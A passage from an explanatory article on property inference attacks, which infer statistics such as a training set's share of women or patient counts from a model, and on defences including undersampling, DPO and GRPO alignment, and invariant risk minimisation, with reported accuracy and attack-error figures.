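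The quality scores are a poor measure of how much these defenses harm the model, because the base model scored 0.846 before any fine-tuning on medical data. Accuracy on the medical calculation data is a better measure. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 on whole records raised it from 17% to 37.4%. Undersampling lowered it to 34.9%, while the alignment methods, DPO and GRPO, kept it at 36.8% and 37.0%. Alignment therefore preserved more of the model's skill here, although the attacks on this data had barely beaten guessing even before any defense was applied.

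The owner also has to anticipate the attacker's prompts. DPO and GRPO trained on the same prompts as the attack. On four new prompts, the error of the patient-counting attack was 4.2 points without a defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. The protection was weakest for prompts that set a scene, such as one asking the model to imagine a consultation.

Both attacks rely on text that the model generates, and the paper leaves other attacks to future work. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also read its weights, and the method does not aim to remove traces of the original ratio from them. The word-counting attacker also did not use shadow models that had gone through the same alignment. Given the results with differential privacy, testing an attacker that does would be the obvious next step.

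### Whether a good model has to leak

Suri and colleagues found that their defences mostly reduced leakage where they made the model worse. Across the defences, the correlation between the models' accuracy on their own task and the average n_leaked was above 0.55. Leakage from the smile detectors was already high after one pass through the training data, before the models were any good, so stopping early does not prevent it. Training far too long reduced the leakage, but only once the models began to overfit, and overfitting makes it easier to detect whether a particular record was in the training data.

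A model cannot both predict accurately and hide which distribution it was trained on when the two candidate distributions call for different predictions. Hartmann and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a sports shop whose surfboard forecasts reveal its customers' hemisphere unless they leave out seasonal changes.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest causal learning as a partial defence. A model that tells cows from camels by the hump, instead of by grass or sand in the background, does not reveal where the photographs were taken. Invariant risk minimisation tries to make models rely on such features by training on data from several sources and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them. On artificial data with two inputs, one a cause of the label and the other an effect of it, attacks were much less successful against a model trained this way than against an ordinary one.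 The model predicted less accurately than the ordinary one on new data from the same sources, but more accurately when the misleading correlation was reversed. In most real data sets, nobody can be sure which inputs are causes.

Undersampling did better than the trade-off would suggest. It lowered the income classifiers' accuracy by 0.4 points and the attack's by 26, at least until the attacker copied the method. This worked because the share of women in the training data is of little use for predicting one person's income when the model already has that person's sex as an input. If the surfboard shop balanced its customers between the hemispheres, however, its forecasts would average summer and winter together and be of little use in either hemisphere. It could instead add the customer's hemisphere as an input, so the model learned both seasonal patterns whatever the mix of customers. In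 theory that would hide the mix without reducing accuracy, but in practice the model would learn the pattern poorly for a hemisphere with few customers, and an attacker could look for that.
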